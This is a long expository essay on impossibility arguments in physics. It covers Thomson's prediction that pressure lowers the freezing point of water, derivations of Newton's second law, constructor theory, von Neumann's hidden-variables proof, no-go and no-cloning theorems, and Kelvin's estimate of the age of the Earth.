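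The problem is easiest to see in a closed cycle. A cylinder holds a kilogram of water at 0 °C, and a load on the piston adds one atmosphere of pressure. As the water freezes, it expands by about 91 cubic centimetres and does about 9.2 joules of work in raising the load. We then slide the load off sideways and let the ice melt. The piston sinks back and the water returns to its original state, but the load is now higher. The water gives out about 334,000 joules of heat in freezing and takes in the same amount in melting. If both happened at 0 °C, a single bath at that temperature could receive the heat and return it, and we would have an engine that runs without any temperature difference.

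James Thomson concluded that the water cannot freeze at 0 °C under the load. The freezing point must fall with pressure, so the water freezes in a slightly colder bath than the one in which the ice melts. The cycle is then an ordinary heat engine, and because it is reversible, it does the maximum work the theorem allows. The fraction of heat that becomes work is 9.2/334,000, which must equal the temperature difference between the baths divided by 273. The difference is therefore 0.0075 °C for each atmosphere, the figure Thomson gave.

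He obtained it from Carnot's original theory, in which no heat is lost. That assumption is wrong, but it barely affected the result, because the 9.2 joules that disappear are a tiny part of the 334,000.

William Thomson tested the prediction and wrote in *The Effect of Pressure in Lowering the Freezing-Point of Water experimentally demonstrated* (1850) that it follows from Carnot's axiom "as a rigorous consequence". At 19 atmospheres the freezing point should fall by only 0.14 °C, or 0.26 °F. He used a thermometer with about 71 divisions to the degree Fahrenheit, and told Michael Faraday that he had found a fall of 0.25 °F. In a letter to Faraday of 10 January 1850, he attributed the close agreement partly to chance, because his pressure gauge and his scale were both uncertain. Four days later he estimated that the result could be wrong by at most a tenth.

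In between, Faraday had asked what would happen to a substance that contracts when it solidifies. For such a substance, the same cycle gives the opposite sign, so pressure helps it solidify and raises its melting point. Most substances behave this way, including spermaceti, which Faraday mentioned.

Physicists soon trusted the effect enough to use it as a tool. An article of 1880 in *Chemical news and Journal of physical science* recommended the freezing point of water as a severe test of a high-pressure gauge's accuracy. The prediction is stronger evidence for the method than Stevin's proof, because the law of slopes was already in print when Stevin published in 1586, whereas the Thomsons calculated the size of the effect before measuring it. For this, the Thomsons needed to know how much water expands and how much heat it gives out when it freezes, but nothing about the structure of ice.

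### Newton's second law

Nordmann has recently tried to derive Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, from the impossibility of perpetual motion and the equal acceleration of all bodies that fall freely at the same place.

Nordmann must first define weight and force without using Newton's law, and he does so by comparing bodies on a balance. This gives a consistent scale only if the comparisons never run in a circle. If x is no heavier than y, and y no heavier than z, then x must be no heavier than z. Otherwise one could exchange the bodies in turn on the balance and return to the starting arrangement with a weight raised. Economists use the same form of argument about an agent who loses money by trading around a circle of preferences.

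The centre of the derivation is the inclined plane. Stevin's law gives the force along the slope as W sin θ. Galileo's gives the acceleration of a body that slides down it as g sin θ, where g is the acceleration of free fall. Nordmann derives Galileo's law from the same exclusion. A body that slides down a smooth slope must reach the bottom with the speed it would have gained by falling straight down, for the same reason that Galileo's ball on its thread climbs to the same level on every path. If the slope has length s and height h, and a is the acceleration along it, the speed v at the bottom satisfies

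v² = 2as = 2gh,

so a is g × h/s, or g sin θ. When we divide the force by the acceleration, the two sines cancel and leave W/g. A body that weighs 98 newtons, for instance, feels a force of 49 newtons on a slope of 30 degrees and accelerates at 4.9 metres per second per second. On a gentler slope that rises 1 metre in 10, the figures are 9.8 and 0.98. The ratio is 10 both times.

This covers only forces due to weight, and only up to the weight of the body itself. To include springs and other sources, Nordmann supposes that two forces that balance each other accelerate the same body differently. One could then speed the body up and the other slow it down over an equal distance, and the body would still be moving at the end. Its remaining motion could raise a weight, while the two sources returned to their starting condition with nothing used up. So forces that balance must produce equal accelerations.

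For forces greater than the body's weight, he compares one body with several identical ones fastened together. If a given push from a spring can throw one brick 12 inches up, it must throw three bricks 4 inches up, or some cycle would yield a gain. This is Feynman's three-for-one rule again, and it implies that the same force gives three bricks a third of the acceleration it gives one. Force divided by acceleration is therefore a fixed property of each body, its inertial mass. Since all bodies fall equally fast, this mass is proportional to the mass found by weighing, and with suitable units force equals mass times acceleration.

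Nordmann concludes that the law must hold in any mechanics that obeys his two principles. His conclusion depends on extra assumptions, most of which he states. He treats bodies as points, and pulleys, levers and springs as frictionless and massless. He assumes that every motion in his set-ups could also run in reverse, and that a given total force produces the same acceleration in a body wherever the body is. He defines all quantities in a frame in which the body is momentarily at rest.

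None of these conditions is the claim that force is proportional to acceleration, so the derivation does not simply assume its conclusion. But they are claims about the world, and they narrow the possibilities a good deal before the argument starts. For example, they rule out a world in which a steady force produces a steady speed, as it roughly does when someone pulls a sledge through mud. Without the assumption about position, the ratio W/g could vary from place to place.

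Nordmann applies the derivation to theories that try to explain the rotation of galaxies without dark matter by changing how bodies respond to very weak forces. He argues that these theories can explain the rotation only if they give up either reversible motion or the usual rule that a body's present position and speed, together with the forces on it, determine how it will move. A supporter can therefore accept every step of the derivation but reject one of these assumptions, and so deny that Newton's law holds in the outer parts of a galaxy.

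## Kinds of impossibility claim

Nordmann's derivation contains two claims of impossibility, and they need different kinds of support. His premise, that no machine can produce work from nothing, is a claim about nature and could turn out to be false. His result, that no mechanics meeting his conditions can break Newton's second law, holds by logic whatever nature is like. People also call things impossible because nobody has managed to do them, or because nobody could afford to keep doing them. Arguments often go wrong when someone defends one kind of claim with evidence for another.

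### Four claims and what would refute them

An impossibility principle, such as the exclusion of perpetual motion, is a general claim about nature that covers every possible means, including machines nobody has thought of. The failure of every machine built so far to break it gives it some support, but successful tests of its exact consequences give it more. William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) tested the principle when he found that pressure lowers the freezing point of water by almost the predicted amount, since a large error would have counted against it. One working machine would refute the principle if people could rule out an outside supply of energy. That is hard when nobody yet knows the supply exists, a problem that also affected Thomson's estimate of the age of the Earth.

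A record of failed attempts covers much less. *The Museum of Unworkable Devices*, an online collection of perpetual motion machines where visitors can try to work out why each one fails, is good evidence about these machines and others like them. But the failure of a thousand overbalanced wheels is little evidence about machines that use magnets. A long run of failures also does not show that a law is responsible. People tried for centuries to build a flying machine, although birds showed that no law forbade flight, and physics did not have to change when somebody succeeded. Hossenfelder (2010), in *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, argues that physicists can never finally settle what is possible in physics.

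An impossibility theorem needs no experiments. One example is that no number of evenly spaced spheres exactly fits both a 45-degree slope and the vertical side. Only a mistake in the proof could overturn this theorem, but it covers only arrangements that meet its conditions. A uniform chain fits the same slope without refuting the theorem, because the chain does not consist of separate spheres.

Some things are possible but too costly for anyone to keep up. Suppose a miller pays men to carry water back uphill to turn his wheel again, and he recovers three quarters of the work they put in. He will soon go broke, so we might say that nobody could run a mill this way. A claim like this rests on a calculation of costs and gains, and it covers only people who face those prices and care about the loss. A rich patron who likes mills could run one at a loss for years. Power companies face different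 prices when they do something very similar. They pump water uphill at night, when electricity is cheap, and let it run down through turbines when electricity is expensive. If they recover three quarters of the energy, they cover its cost as long as the day price is at least a third higher than the night price.

### Principle theories and constructive theories

Carnot could set a limit for all engines without studying their parts, and Einstein thought a whole theory could work this way. In *Time, Space, and Gravitation* (London *Times*, 28 November 1919), he distinguished two kinds of physical theory. Constructive theories build complex phenomena from simple parts. His example was the kinetic theory of gases, which explains the behaviour of a gas by the movement of its molecules. Principle theories start from general facts that hold in every observed case and derive mathematical conditions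 from them. His example was thermodynamics, which starts from the fact that perpetual motion never occurs in ordinary experience.

The Thomsons' work on ice followed the principle method. A constructive explanation would start from the molecules, which are arranged more loosely in ice than in water, so that pressure favours the liquid. The looser arrangement also explains why water expands when it freezes, which the Thomsons had to take from measurement. Einstein thought principle theories have more secure foundations and greater logical perfection, while constructive theories are clearer, more adaptable and more comprehensive. He added that when we say we understand something in nature, we mean that we have a constructive theory of it.

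Einstein classed relativity as a principle theory. Special relativity starts from the principles that the laws of nature are the same for all observers who move steadily relative to one another, and that light in a vacuum always travels at the same speed, whatever the speed of its source. The first principle can also be stated as an impossibility: nobody shut inside a smoothly moving carriage can find out by any experiment how fast it is going.

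These two principles yield exact numbers in much the same way as Stevin's chain. A light clock ticks whenever a pulse of light crosses between two mirrors, in this case one 4 feet above the other. If the clock flies past us sideways at 60 per cent of the speed of light, the mirrors move 3 feet while the light travels 5 feet, along the long side of a right-angled triangle whose short sides are 3 and 4 feet. The light travels 5 feet instead of 4, so to us the clock runs at four fifths of its normal rate. A wristwatch travelling with it must slow down equally, or the traveller could compare the two and detect the motion. The light clock is the easy case, like the vertical side of Stevin's triangle, and the impossibility of detecting the motion extends the result to every other clock, however it works.

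The mathematician and historian of science E. T. Whittaker called such starting points "postulates of impotence". According to *No-way physics* (Crease, 2007), Whittaker held that a postulate of this kind expresses a firm belief that nobody will ever manage to do a certain thing, whatever method they try. This belief distinguishes it from a record of failures. The postulate does not mention any measurement or equation, and it does not follow directly from any finite number of experiments. For example, Whittaker regarded thermodynamics as a set of deductions from its postulates of impotence. He thought that in the distant future each branch of science might start from its own postulate, as Euclid's geometry starts from axioms.

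Crease adds the uncertainty principle and the impossibility of travelling faster than light or detecting absolute motion. He thinks that such claims attract physicists who look for loopholes, and that the search is useful even when it fails. In 1926 Pascual Jordan suggested that a microscope cooled to absolute zero could measure an electron's exact position. Crease believes that this made Werner Heisenberg think about how an instrument affects what it observes, which led him to the uncertainty principle.

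### Constructor theory

The physicist David Deutsch wants to go further than Whittaker and state all the laws of physics in terms of what can and cannot be done. He set out this approach in *Constructor Theory* (2012) and developed it with Chiara Marletto. The theory's basic unit is the task, a change from one state of a system to another. "Raise 1 pound by a foot and change nothing else" is an impossible task, while "raise 1 pound by a foot and lower another pound by a foot" is a possible one. A constructor, such as one of Feynman's lifting machines, is anything that can perform a task and remain able to perform it again.

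No real machine performs a task perfectly, since there is always some friction. *Constructor Theory of Probability* (2015) therefore defines a task as impossible if a law of physics forbids a constructor from carrying it out with arbitrary accuracy and reliability. All other tasks are possible, even if nobody knows how to perform them. *Constructor Theory of Information* (2014) defines constructor theory partly by the fact that its laws do not mention particular constructors.

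The composition principle is a proposed law that any combination of possible tasks is possible. Feynman's argument about lifting machines fits it well. If a machine could lift a weight higher than a reversible machine can, combining its task with the reversible machine's task run backwards would raise a weight and change nothing else. That combination is impossible, so one of the two tasks must be impossible.

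Deutsch and Marletto also apply the approach to information. In her book *The Science of Can and Can't*, Marletto argues that a microchip can carry information only because it could be in a different state from the one it is in. Reviewing the book in *Learning from the impossible*, Ball (2021) responded that such questions have a longer history than she acknowledges, and found it odd that she left out Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so makes heat flow from cold to hot.

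It is also unclear how much constructor theory adds to the laws it restates. *String Diagrams for Quantum Foundations, Computing and Natural Language Processing* (2026) quotes Deutsch as saying that other theories specify which tasks exist, which are impossible, and why. If quantum mechanics specifies the impossible tasks, constructor theory's contribution has to come from general laws such as the composition principle.

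Another difficulty is that the theory has no place for chance at the basic level. *Constructor theory of time* (2025) allows no third option between possible and impossible. A law that half of all atoms of some kind will decay within an hour does not fit, so Deutsch and Marletto need a version of quantum theory in which nothing fundamentally happens by chance. Physicists who think that atoms really decay at random will reject the approach. The 2025 paper also deals with a gap in the theory, which needed a separate account of time because a task specifies a change but not how long it takes.

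### Von Neumann's proof

The best-known dispute about an impossibility theorem in physics also concerns chance. Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of different results. Hidden variables would be further facts about a particle that settled every result in advance. In a 1932 book, the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that many physicists thought ruled them out. Dardashti (2021) opens *No-Go Theorems* with this proof because experts have disagreed about it for more than eighty years. Two physicists called it a rather decisive answer in 1963, and the physicist John Bell later called it foolish.

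Von Neumann assumed that every physical quantity corresponds to an operator, a mathematical object that acts on quantum states, and that adding quantities corresponds to adding their operators. He also assumed that, for any quantities R and S in any collection of particles, the average of R + S must equal the average of R plus the average of S.

The assumption about averages is trivial if an experimenter can measure R and S together, because R + S is then the sum of the two readings. But quantum mechanics has pairs of quantities that nobody can measure together, and measuring their sum takes a separate experiment. For example, measuring an electron's spin along any direction gives +1 or −1 in suitable units. Call the spins along two perpendicular directions X and Y. To measure X + Y, an experimenter measures the spin along the direction halfway between the two directions and multiplies the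 result by √2, which always gives about +1.41 or −1.41.

Suppose hidden variables fix all three results for an electron. X and Y are each +1 or −1, so their sum is 2, 0 or −2, but the third result has to be 1.41 or −1.41. In a group of electrons with identical hidden variables, the averages equal these fixed values, so they do not add up either. If averages must add up in every group, no such group can exist, and so there are no hidden variables.

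Grete Hermann, a German mathematician and philosopher, found the weak point in 1935. Quantum mechanics guarantees that averages add up only in the collections it describes. If 1,000 electrons are prepared so that X is always +1, measuring Y will give +1 for about 500 of them and −1 for the other 500. Measuring X + Y instead will give +1.41 for about 854 and −1.41 for about 146. The averages of X, Y and X + Y are 1, 0 and 1, so they add up for the whole collection, and they can do so even if the values do not add up for any single electron.

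A theory of hidden variables has to reproduce the averages for the whole collection, but it need not satisfy the same rule for each smaller group. Hermann argued that von Neumann could apply the rule to smaller groups only by assuming that no hidden feature distinguishes them from the whole, which is what he had to prove. Physicists ignored her objection. Bell made it independently in 1966, calling the addition of averages "a quite peculiar property of quantum mechanical states". *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell* (2018), a reissue of a 1993 article by the physicist David Mermin, describes how Bell then constructed a hidden-variables model for a single spin.

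A much more complete example already existed. In 1952 David Bohm published a theory, similar to one Louis de Broglie had presented in 1927, in which every particle always has a definite position and a wave guides its motion. Oldofredi (2026) explains in *Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics* that Bohm's theory does not alter the standard equations. It treats a measurement of spin as an interaction between the particle and the apparatus rather than the discovery of a value the particle already had.

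In *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, Dieks (2018) defends von Neumann, arguing that he used the addition of averages to define R + S for quantities that cannot be measured together, so it makes no sense to call the rule false. On his reading, von Neumann proved only that hidden variables cannot have the mathematical structure of quantum mechanics, and Bohm's theory confirms this. Dieks also translates a passage in which von Neumann wrote that it would be an exaggeration to say that causality was finished, since quantum mechanics might be false.

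Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, reply that von Neumann's other assumptions already define the sum of two quantities as the quantity that corresponds to the sum of their operators. That the averages add is then a real claim, which could be false in the smaller groups. *von Neumann's Theorem Revisited* (2021) still sides with Dieks.

Dieks seems right that von Neumann was more cautious than his reputation suggests. But von Neumann also wrote that quantum mechanics would have to be "objectively false" for hidden variables to exist, and on this point Mermin and Schack have the better argument, because giving up the addition of averages within the smaller groups changes nothing that quantum mechanics predicts. Everyone in the dispute accepts von Neumann's algebra, but they disagree about which assumption to give up and how much would be lost with it.

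Later theorems ruled out more hidden-variable theories by making weaker assumptions. Bell required averages to add up only for quantities that an experimenter can measure together, and still ruled out hidden variables for systems more complex than a single spin. He then criticised his own proof for assuming that the result of a measurement does not depend on what else is measured with it. His most famous theorem, from 1964, applies to theories in which nothing can instantly influence distant things. It does not rule out Bohm's theory, in which particles influence one another at a distance. Gerard 't Hooft and a few others reject a different assumption and still work on hidden variables without such influences.

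### Which assumption to give up

Dardashti concludes that physicists have often misread such theorems. In his analysis, a no-go theorem (the physicists' name for an impossibility theorem) combines a goal, such as finding hidden variables, with physical assumptions, the mathematics that represents them, and a framework such as a particular theory. The proof shows that these conflict with each other or with something well established, but it does not show which of them to give up. Physicists tend to give up the goal, because everything else looks like established physics.

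His main example concerns symmetries. Some symmetries involve space and time, such as the laws of physics staying the same after a rotation. Others exchange types of particle, such as the proton and the neutron, which the strong nuclear force affects in the same way. In the 1960s, physicists hoped to merge the two kinds, partly to explain why the proton and the neutron have slightly different masses. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that, under five conditions, the two kinds can exist together but cannot mix. Most work on the problem then stopped.

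In the early 1970s, three groups working on other questions found theories that do mix spacetime and internal symmetries, now known as supersymmetry. Their first papers did not mention the Coleman–Mandula theorem. Coleman and Mandula had assumed, without listing it as a condition, that symmetries obey an ordinary algebra, in which one compares two operations A and B by calculating AB − BA. The new theories used a more general algebra, which also allows AB + BA for some operations. This algebra had been in the mathematical literature since the mid-1950s.

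Dardashti therefore recommends reading no-go theorems, at least at first, as "go theorems", because each shows where physicists might find a way around it. If people then try the alternatives without success, the case for giving up the goal becomes stronger. His examples are theorems that physicists later got around, so they do not show how often this happens. But his main point does not depend on the frequency, since a contradiction between several assumptions never shows which one is false. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) similarly defines no-go theorems as proofs that at least one of a set of assumptions must be given up.

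The same approach works outside physics. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023) describes how later researchers avoided this result by having voters grade the options instead.

Whether a change of assumptions counts as success depends on the goal. Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, argues that some theorems about quantum physics lose their force when the question is what we can build. Bell's theorem of 1964, for example, constrains theories in which distant particles cannot signal to each other. An engineer who wants an ordinary computer to reproduce the statistics of quantum particles can connect its parts with a wire, but this doesn't explain how the particles produce those statistics without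 one.

Sometimes an impossibility result can't be avoided by dropping one of its conditions, because the question requires all of them. The containment theorem for AI rules out a single program that correctly predicts, for every possible program, whether it will cause harm. A method that works for only some programs doesn't help someone who needs one that works for all of them. The theorem therefore needs a different reading from Coleman and Mandula's, which can be avoided by relaxing a condition.

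## When a general impossibility settles a question

Anyone who wants to escape an impossibility theorem looks for a condition to relax. An argument that applies an impossibility principle to a particular case has conditions too, although people seldom write them down. There are five:

1. The principle has strong support that does not depend on the case in question.
2. The scope of the principle includes the case.
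3. The argument counts everything that goes into the system and everything that comes out.
4. The question is about a total, a limit or a balance, and not about a rate or a mechanism.
5. The excluded event really would happen if the supposition were true.

Stevin's proof meets all five. An argument that fails one of them can start from a true principle and still reach a false conclusion.

### Meeting and missing the conditions

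Stevin's readers had evidence against perpetual motion from wheels and water, and none of it depended on a rule about slopes. The physicist Eugene Wigner had no such evidence for his 1961 argument, which seemed to show that quantum mechanics leaves almost no room for living things that reproduce. Ghirardi (2013) explains the argument in *Entanglement, Nonlocality, Superluminal Signaling and Cloning*. Wigner described an organism by N unknown numbers, the leftovers of its food by R, and the food itself by N × R. For the organism to copy itself, these N + R + NR unknowns must satisfy N²R equations. If N and R are both 10, there are 1,000 equations and only 120 unknowns, and for a real organism the gap is far larger. Wigner thought that a solution would be a miracle. But he had assumed, without separate evidence, that the interaction between an organism and its food is like one picked at random.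 The chemist Manfred Eigen replied in 1971 that Wigner had ignored the molecules that carry instructions for copying. The belief that a current cannot turn a compass needle lying parallel to it failed in a similar way, because it rested on experience that did not include magnets.

It is easy to misjudge which cases an impossibility proof covers when two cases look alike. The measured properties of two entangled particles remain linked however far apart the particles are. Ghirardi and his colleagues proved that nothing done to one particle changes the probabilities of the results for the other, so nobody can use the link to send a signal. The proof covers every scheme that relies on such a pair. The physicist Shiekh later proposed a signalling scheme that used a single particle whose wave is split between two distant places. Ghirardi thought that nobody could believe it would work, but he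 granted that the proof did not cover it and refuted it separately. Von Neumann overlooked this kind of limit when he applied a rule about averages to groups of particles for which quantum mechanics does not guarantee it.

The wording of a principle sometimes limits which questions it can settle. In *On a Universal Tendency in Nature to the Dissipation of Mechanical Energy* (1852), William Thomson, Lord Kelvin, gave a version of the second law of thermodynamics. He held that nobody can obtain work by cooling matter below the temperature of the coldest objects around it "by means of inanimate material agency", so this version doesn't settle whether living things could do it.

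The inputs and outputs of Stevin's chain are easy to count, because only weight does any work on it. The Sun's are harder to count. Kelvin assumed that its heat came from the gravitational energy released when matter fell together to form it. According to American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007), this was the only plausible source anyone knew of, and Kelvin calculated that it could keep the Sun shining at its present rate for no more than 100 million years. But the Sun gets its energy by fusing hydrogen into helium, and it has been shining for more than 40 times as long.

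A principle can also correctly limit a total without determining a rate. Carnot's theorem limits the work an engine can get from a given amount of heat, but a factory owner who wants to know how much power an engine will deliver needs other facts, such as how fast heat passes through the cylinder walls.

The philosopher Karl Popper argued against quantum mechanics from an impossibility that the theory does not imply. He imagined two particles with matching positions that fly apart towards two slits, one on the left and one on the right. Narrowing the right-hand slit makes the position of the particle there more definite, so by the uncertainty principle its direction becomes less definite and it scatters more widely. Popper thought that quantum mechanics must predict the same for the particle on the left, because narrowing one slit also tells us more about where the other particle is. A person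 on the left could then see at once what somebody had done on the right, which relativity forbids. Popper expected no extra scatter on the left, and thought that this would prove quantum mechanics wrong. But Ghirardi points out that quantum mechanics does not predict any extra scatter there either, so its absence is no evidence against the theory. Stevin, by contrast, showed step by step why an unbalanced chain would never stop.

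### What the study of a design can miss

Someone who doubts that a machine will work can also analyze its design, working out what it will do from its parts and how they act on each other. This has to be done separately for each design, and overlooking a single force can make the result wrong.

Suppose an inventor fixes light, hollow boxes to an endless belt that runs up through a tank of water 10 feet deep and down through the air outside. Each box has a volume of one cubic foot, so the water pushes it up with a force of 62 pounds. The weights of the boxes on the two sides cancel. Each box yields 558 foot-pounds of work as it rises 9 feet under water and another 31 as it emerges through the surface. The belt gains 589 foot-pounds from each box, so it seems bound to run forever.

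The inventor has forgotten the valve at the bottom of the tank, where each box must be pushed in against the water pressure. As the box enters, its top face moves from 10 feet below the surface to 9, so the average force is 62 × 9.5, or 589 pounds, over one foot. Pushing the box in therefore takes exactly the 589 foot-pounds of work that it yields on the way up.

If the inventor changes the shape of the boxes or moves the valve to the side of the tank, the analyst has to redo the analysis, but the impossibility of perpetual motion rules out every variation, including those nobody has drawn yet.

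The same thing happened with proposals for sending signals faster than light. In 1979 Nick Herbert, a physicist in California, circulated a scheme called QUICK, which used entangled pairs of photons. Bob measures either the linear or the circular polarization of his photon, and Alice's photon then has the same kind of polarization. Her photon passes through a half-wave plate, which a circularly polarized photon should twist slightly and a linearly polarized one should not. Alice watches the plate to learn immediately which measurement Bob chose. The idea had some experimental basis, because in 1936 Richard Beth had measured the twist that circularly polarized light gives to such a plate.

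The physicist Henry Stapp objected that the effect would disappear in the average over many photons, but Herbert's argument concerned single photons. Ghirardi and his colleague Tullio Weber found the flaw in the plate. Beth had sent an enormous number of photons through his plate. To act on one photon in exactly the same way, a plate would have to be infinitely heavy, and then the photon could not turn it. Two other papers of the time instead used spinning particles and measuring instruments, and needed a separate refutation.

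The general proof about entangled pairs made this case-by-case work unnecessary. It also helps analysts find the fault in a new design, because some step in the design must break a rule of quantum mechanics. When Daniel Greenberger proposed an elaborate arrangement of beam splitters for sending signals, Ghirardi traced the effect to a single operation that turns two different states into the same state, which quantum mechanics does not allow. Anyone who could perform that operation could send a signal with only one pair of particles and no beam splitters.

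Herbert's next proposal, FLASH, led to the no-cloning theorem. It added a laser that would turn Alice's photon into many identical copies, so that she could measure them in different ways and work out Bob's choice. In *How the No-Cloning Theorem Got its Name*, Peres recalls that as a referee he knew the paper was wrong because it contradicted special relativity. But Herbert's reasoning didn't use relativity, so the error had to be elsewhere, and Peres recommended publication in the hope that people would look for it. The error was assuming that a laser could copy any photon perfectly. Suppose a machine copies vertically and horizontally polarized photons perfectly. A circularly polarized photon is an equal combination of the two, and because quantum mechanics is linear, the machine must act on each part of the combination as it would act on that part alone. If the two output photons are then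 tested for vertical or horizontal polarization, the results always agree. The results for two true copies of a circularly polarized photon would disagree half the time, so no machine can perfectly copy every photon. William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek published this theorem in 1982, and so, independently, did Dennis Dieks. According to *Optical Quantum Cloning*, Dieks also used the impossibility of signalling as a premise, arguing that perfect copying is impossible because it would allow signalling. Ghirardi, the other referee, had already used the argument from linearity in 1981 to recommend rejecting Herbert's paper. Ortigoso (2017), in *Twelve years before the quantum no-cloning theorem*, found a still earlier proof, published by James Park in 1970 in the first issue of the journal that later published FLASH.

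### The force that moves a wagon

Peres could be sure that FLASH would fail before anyone knew why. In other cases the principle doesn't settle the question, and the answer depends entirely on the details of the design. Stevin drew this distinction himself. In his book on practical machines, he considered a wagon that weighs 2,000 pounds with its load, on a hill that rises 1 foot for every 4 feet of road. The weight and the slope are enough to show that a horse can hold it there with a pull of 500 pounds. The harness then presses on the horse's chest as hard as a 500-pound bale would press on its back.

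To draw the wagon up the hill, the horse must also overcome the impediments to motion, for which Stevin had no rule. Suppose that they amount to 50 pounds on a hard road and 400 pounds in sand. The horse then needs to pull with a little over 550 pounds on the road and 900 in the sand. Neither figure would make a perpetual motion machine possible, so we cannot use the impossibility of such machines to choose between them and have to measure the resistance instead.

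The calculated force is still useful because it is the minimum needed. Van Dyck describes it as a theoretical limit on what a machine can achieve. One of Stevin's examples is a treadwheel for hauling barges over a dam. A 150-pound man walks inside the wheel, which multiplies his weight by six, so the rope pulls with 900 pounds. On a dam that rises 1 foot in 3, this holds a barge of 2,700 pounds. To raise the barge by 1 foot, the rope must move 3 feet, and the man has to climb the equivalent of 18 feet. A builder can replace the wheel with pulleys or gears, but no arrangement will let a man of that weight do the job with less climbing. The number of extra men needed to get the barge moving depends on the friction, which the builder must find by trial.

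Stevin applied the balance of force and distance to an extreme case, a machine of cogwheels he called the Almighty. Each added wheel multiplies the force again, and he calculated that with enough of them a child could move the Earth. Ten years of cranking would raise it by 1/2,400,000,000,000,000 of a foot. He applied the principle correctly, but the calculation does not show whether the cogwheels' teeth would break, as they would on any real machine.

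On an ideal road, smooth and hard, a horse pulls best when the traces, the straps that join it to the wagon, run parallel to the road. Stevin wrote that on rough or sandy ground it is better to fix them lower at the back, which Dutch carriers already knew from experience.

### Kelvin's age of the Earth

Arguments that mix a principle with a model of how something works are harder to judge. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth is the best-known example. He had a sound principle, fairly good data and correct mathematics, but his answer was about 45 times too small.

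Many geologists of Kelvin's time set no limit on the Earth's age. In 1867 Kelvin asked the Scottish geologist Andrew Ramsay whether geological history could have lasted a billion years, and Ramsay said it certainly could. Kelvin tried ten billion, and Ramsay agreed again. Kelvin thought physics ruled this out. The ground gets warmer by roughly 1 degree Fahrenheit for every 50 feet of depth. Since heat flows from hot to cold, the Earth must be constantly losing heat, and that heat must come from somewhere.

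The geologist Charles Lyell had suggested a source of heat that would never run out. In his proposal, substances deep in the Earth combine chemically and give off heat, the heat drives electric currents, and the currents separate the substances so that they can combine again. Kelvin replied in his 1862 paper *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* that this violates the principles of science exactly as much as the belief that a self-winding clock can go for ever. His objection meets all five conditions. Whatever the details of the chemistry, the substances return to their starting state after each cycle, yet heat has escaped through the ground and nothing has come in to replace it.

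Kelvin was more careful about a chemical fire that burns only once. It violates no principle, and he called it "extremely improbable" but not absolutely impossible. He preferred to treat the Earth as a warm, chemically inert body that is cooling. The impossibility of perpetual motion did not support this judgement about the Earth's interior.

He assumed that the Earth had once been molten and had become solid throughout at a single temperature, the melting point of rock, which he put at about 7,000 °F. From then on the surface stayed cool, and heat moved through the solid rock only by conduction. At first only a thin outer layer cools, so the temperature rises steeply with depth. As the cool layer thickens, the rise becomes gentler. The French mathematician Joseph Fourier had worked out how this happens. The thickness of the layer grows with the square root of the time, so a layer twice as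 thick takes four times as long to form. The rise in temperature near the surface therefore shows how long the Earth has been cooling. If T is the starting temperature compared with the surface, G the rise in temperature per foot of depth, and κ the diffusivity of rock, which measures how quickly differences of temperature even out, the age is

t = T² / (πκG²).

With T = 7,000, G = 1/50 and κ = 400 square feet a year, this gives about 98 million years, Kelvin's figure. If rock melts at 10,000 °F, the age is 200 million years. He allowed for wide uncertainty about the properties of rock and concluded that the Earth had probably become solid between 20 million and 400 million years ago. If it were older, he argued, the ground would warm with depth more slowly than anyone had measured.

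American Scientist reports that repeating Kelvin's calculation of the Earth's age with the best modern values still gives between 24 million and 96 million years, so his data were not the problem.

The conservation of energy by itself gives a much looser limit. In *The "Doctrine of Uniformity" in Geology Briefly Refuted* (1865), Kelvin estimated that the Earth loses enough heat to cool a ball of rock its size by 1 °C in about 1.9 million years. He pointed out that this rate cannot have lasted 20 billion years, because the lost heat would have been more than enough to melt the whole Earth. But a ball of rock whose interior started 3,900 °C (7,000 °F) hotter than its surface could have supplied today's loss for about 7 billion years. If there was no other source of heat, this rules out Ramsay's ten billion years but not his one billion.

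Kelvin's much lower limit of 400 million years came from his assumption that the Earth's heat reaches the surface by conduction through solid rock. Conduction is so slow that, in his model, the Earth has lost only about 3 per cent of its heat in 98 million years.

John Perry, an engineer and former assistant of Kelvin's, saw the weakness in 1894. He tried to persuade Kelvin in private and failed, so he published his criticism in *Nature* in January 1895. He thought it hopeless to look for a mistake in Kelvin's arithmetic and examined the assumptions instead. If heat travels more easily deep in the Earth than near the surface, the interior can go on warming the outer layer, and the steep rise in temperature with depth near the surface lasts much longer.

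In Perry's simplest model, a solid lid 50 kilometres thick covers a fluid that mixes as it cools. The ground warms by about 36 °C per kilometre, so the fluid just under the lid should now be at about 1,800 °C, after starting at 3,900 °C. The heat escaping through the lid at any moment is proportional to the temperature beneath it. If r is the radius of the Earth and L the thickness of the lid, the cooling takes

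t = (rL / 3κ) × ln(3,900 / 1,800),

which is about 2.2 billion years with Kelvin's own value for κ. Perry concluded that the measurements near the surface were consistent with any age up to 2 or 3 billion years. Computer models of the Earth's interior have since confirmed that his reasoning was sound.

Kelvin had reasons to think the interior was solid. Experiments suggested that molten rock shrinks by about a fifth when it freezes, so a crust that formed on a molten Earth would have broken up and sunk. Measurements of the tides showed that the Earth resists bending as steel does. Perry answered that rock could be rigid for a short time and still flow over a very long one. He compared it with shoemaker's wax, which Kelvin used in demonstrations. Kelvin would put a layer of wax on water, with corks underneath and bullets on top. Nothing seemed to happen, but a year later the corks had risen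 through the wax and the bullets had sunk through it. Perry granted that rock is not wax, but added that "10⁹ years is a long time, and the forces are great!"

Perry had also suggested that hot rock might conduct heat better than cold rock, and Kelvin concentrated on this. In a reply reprinted in Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, he cited a letter from Robert Weber as evidence that the idea had no basis. Later that year, *On the Age of the World as depending on the Condition of the Interior* reported that further experiments had contradicted Perry's suggestion and that Kelvin had reduced his estimate of the Earth's age to about 24 million years. But the experiments were on solid rock, so they did not apply to an interior that flows.

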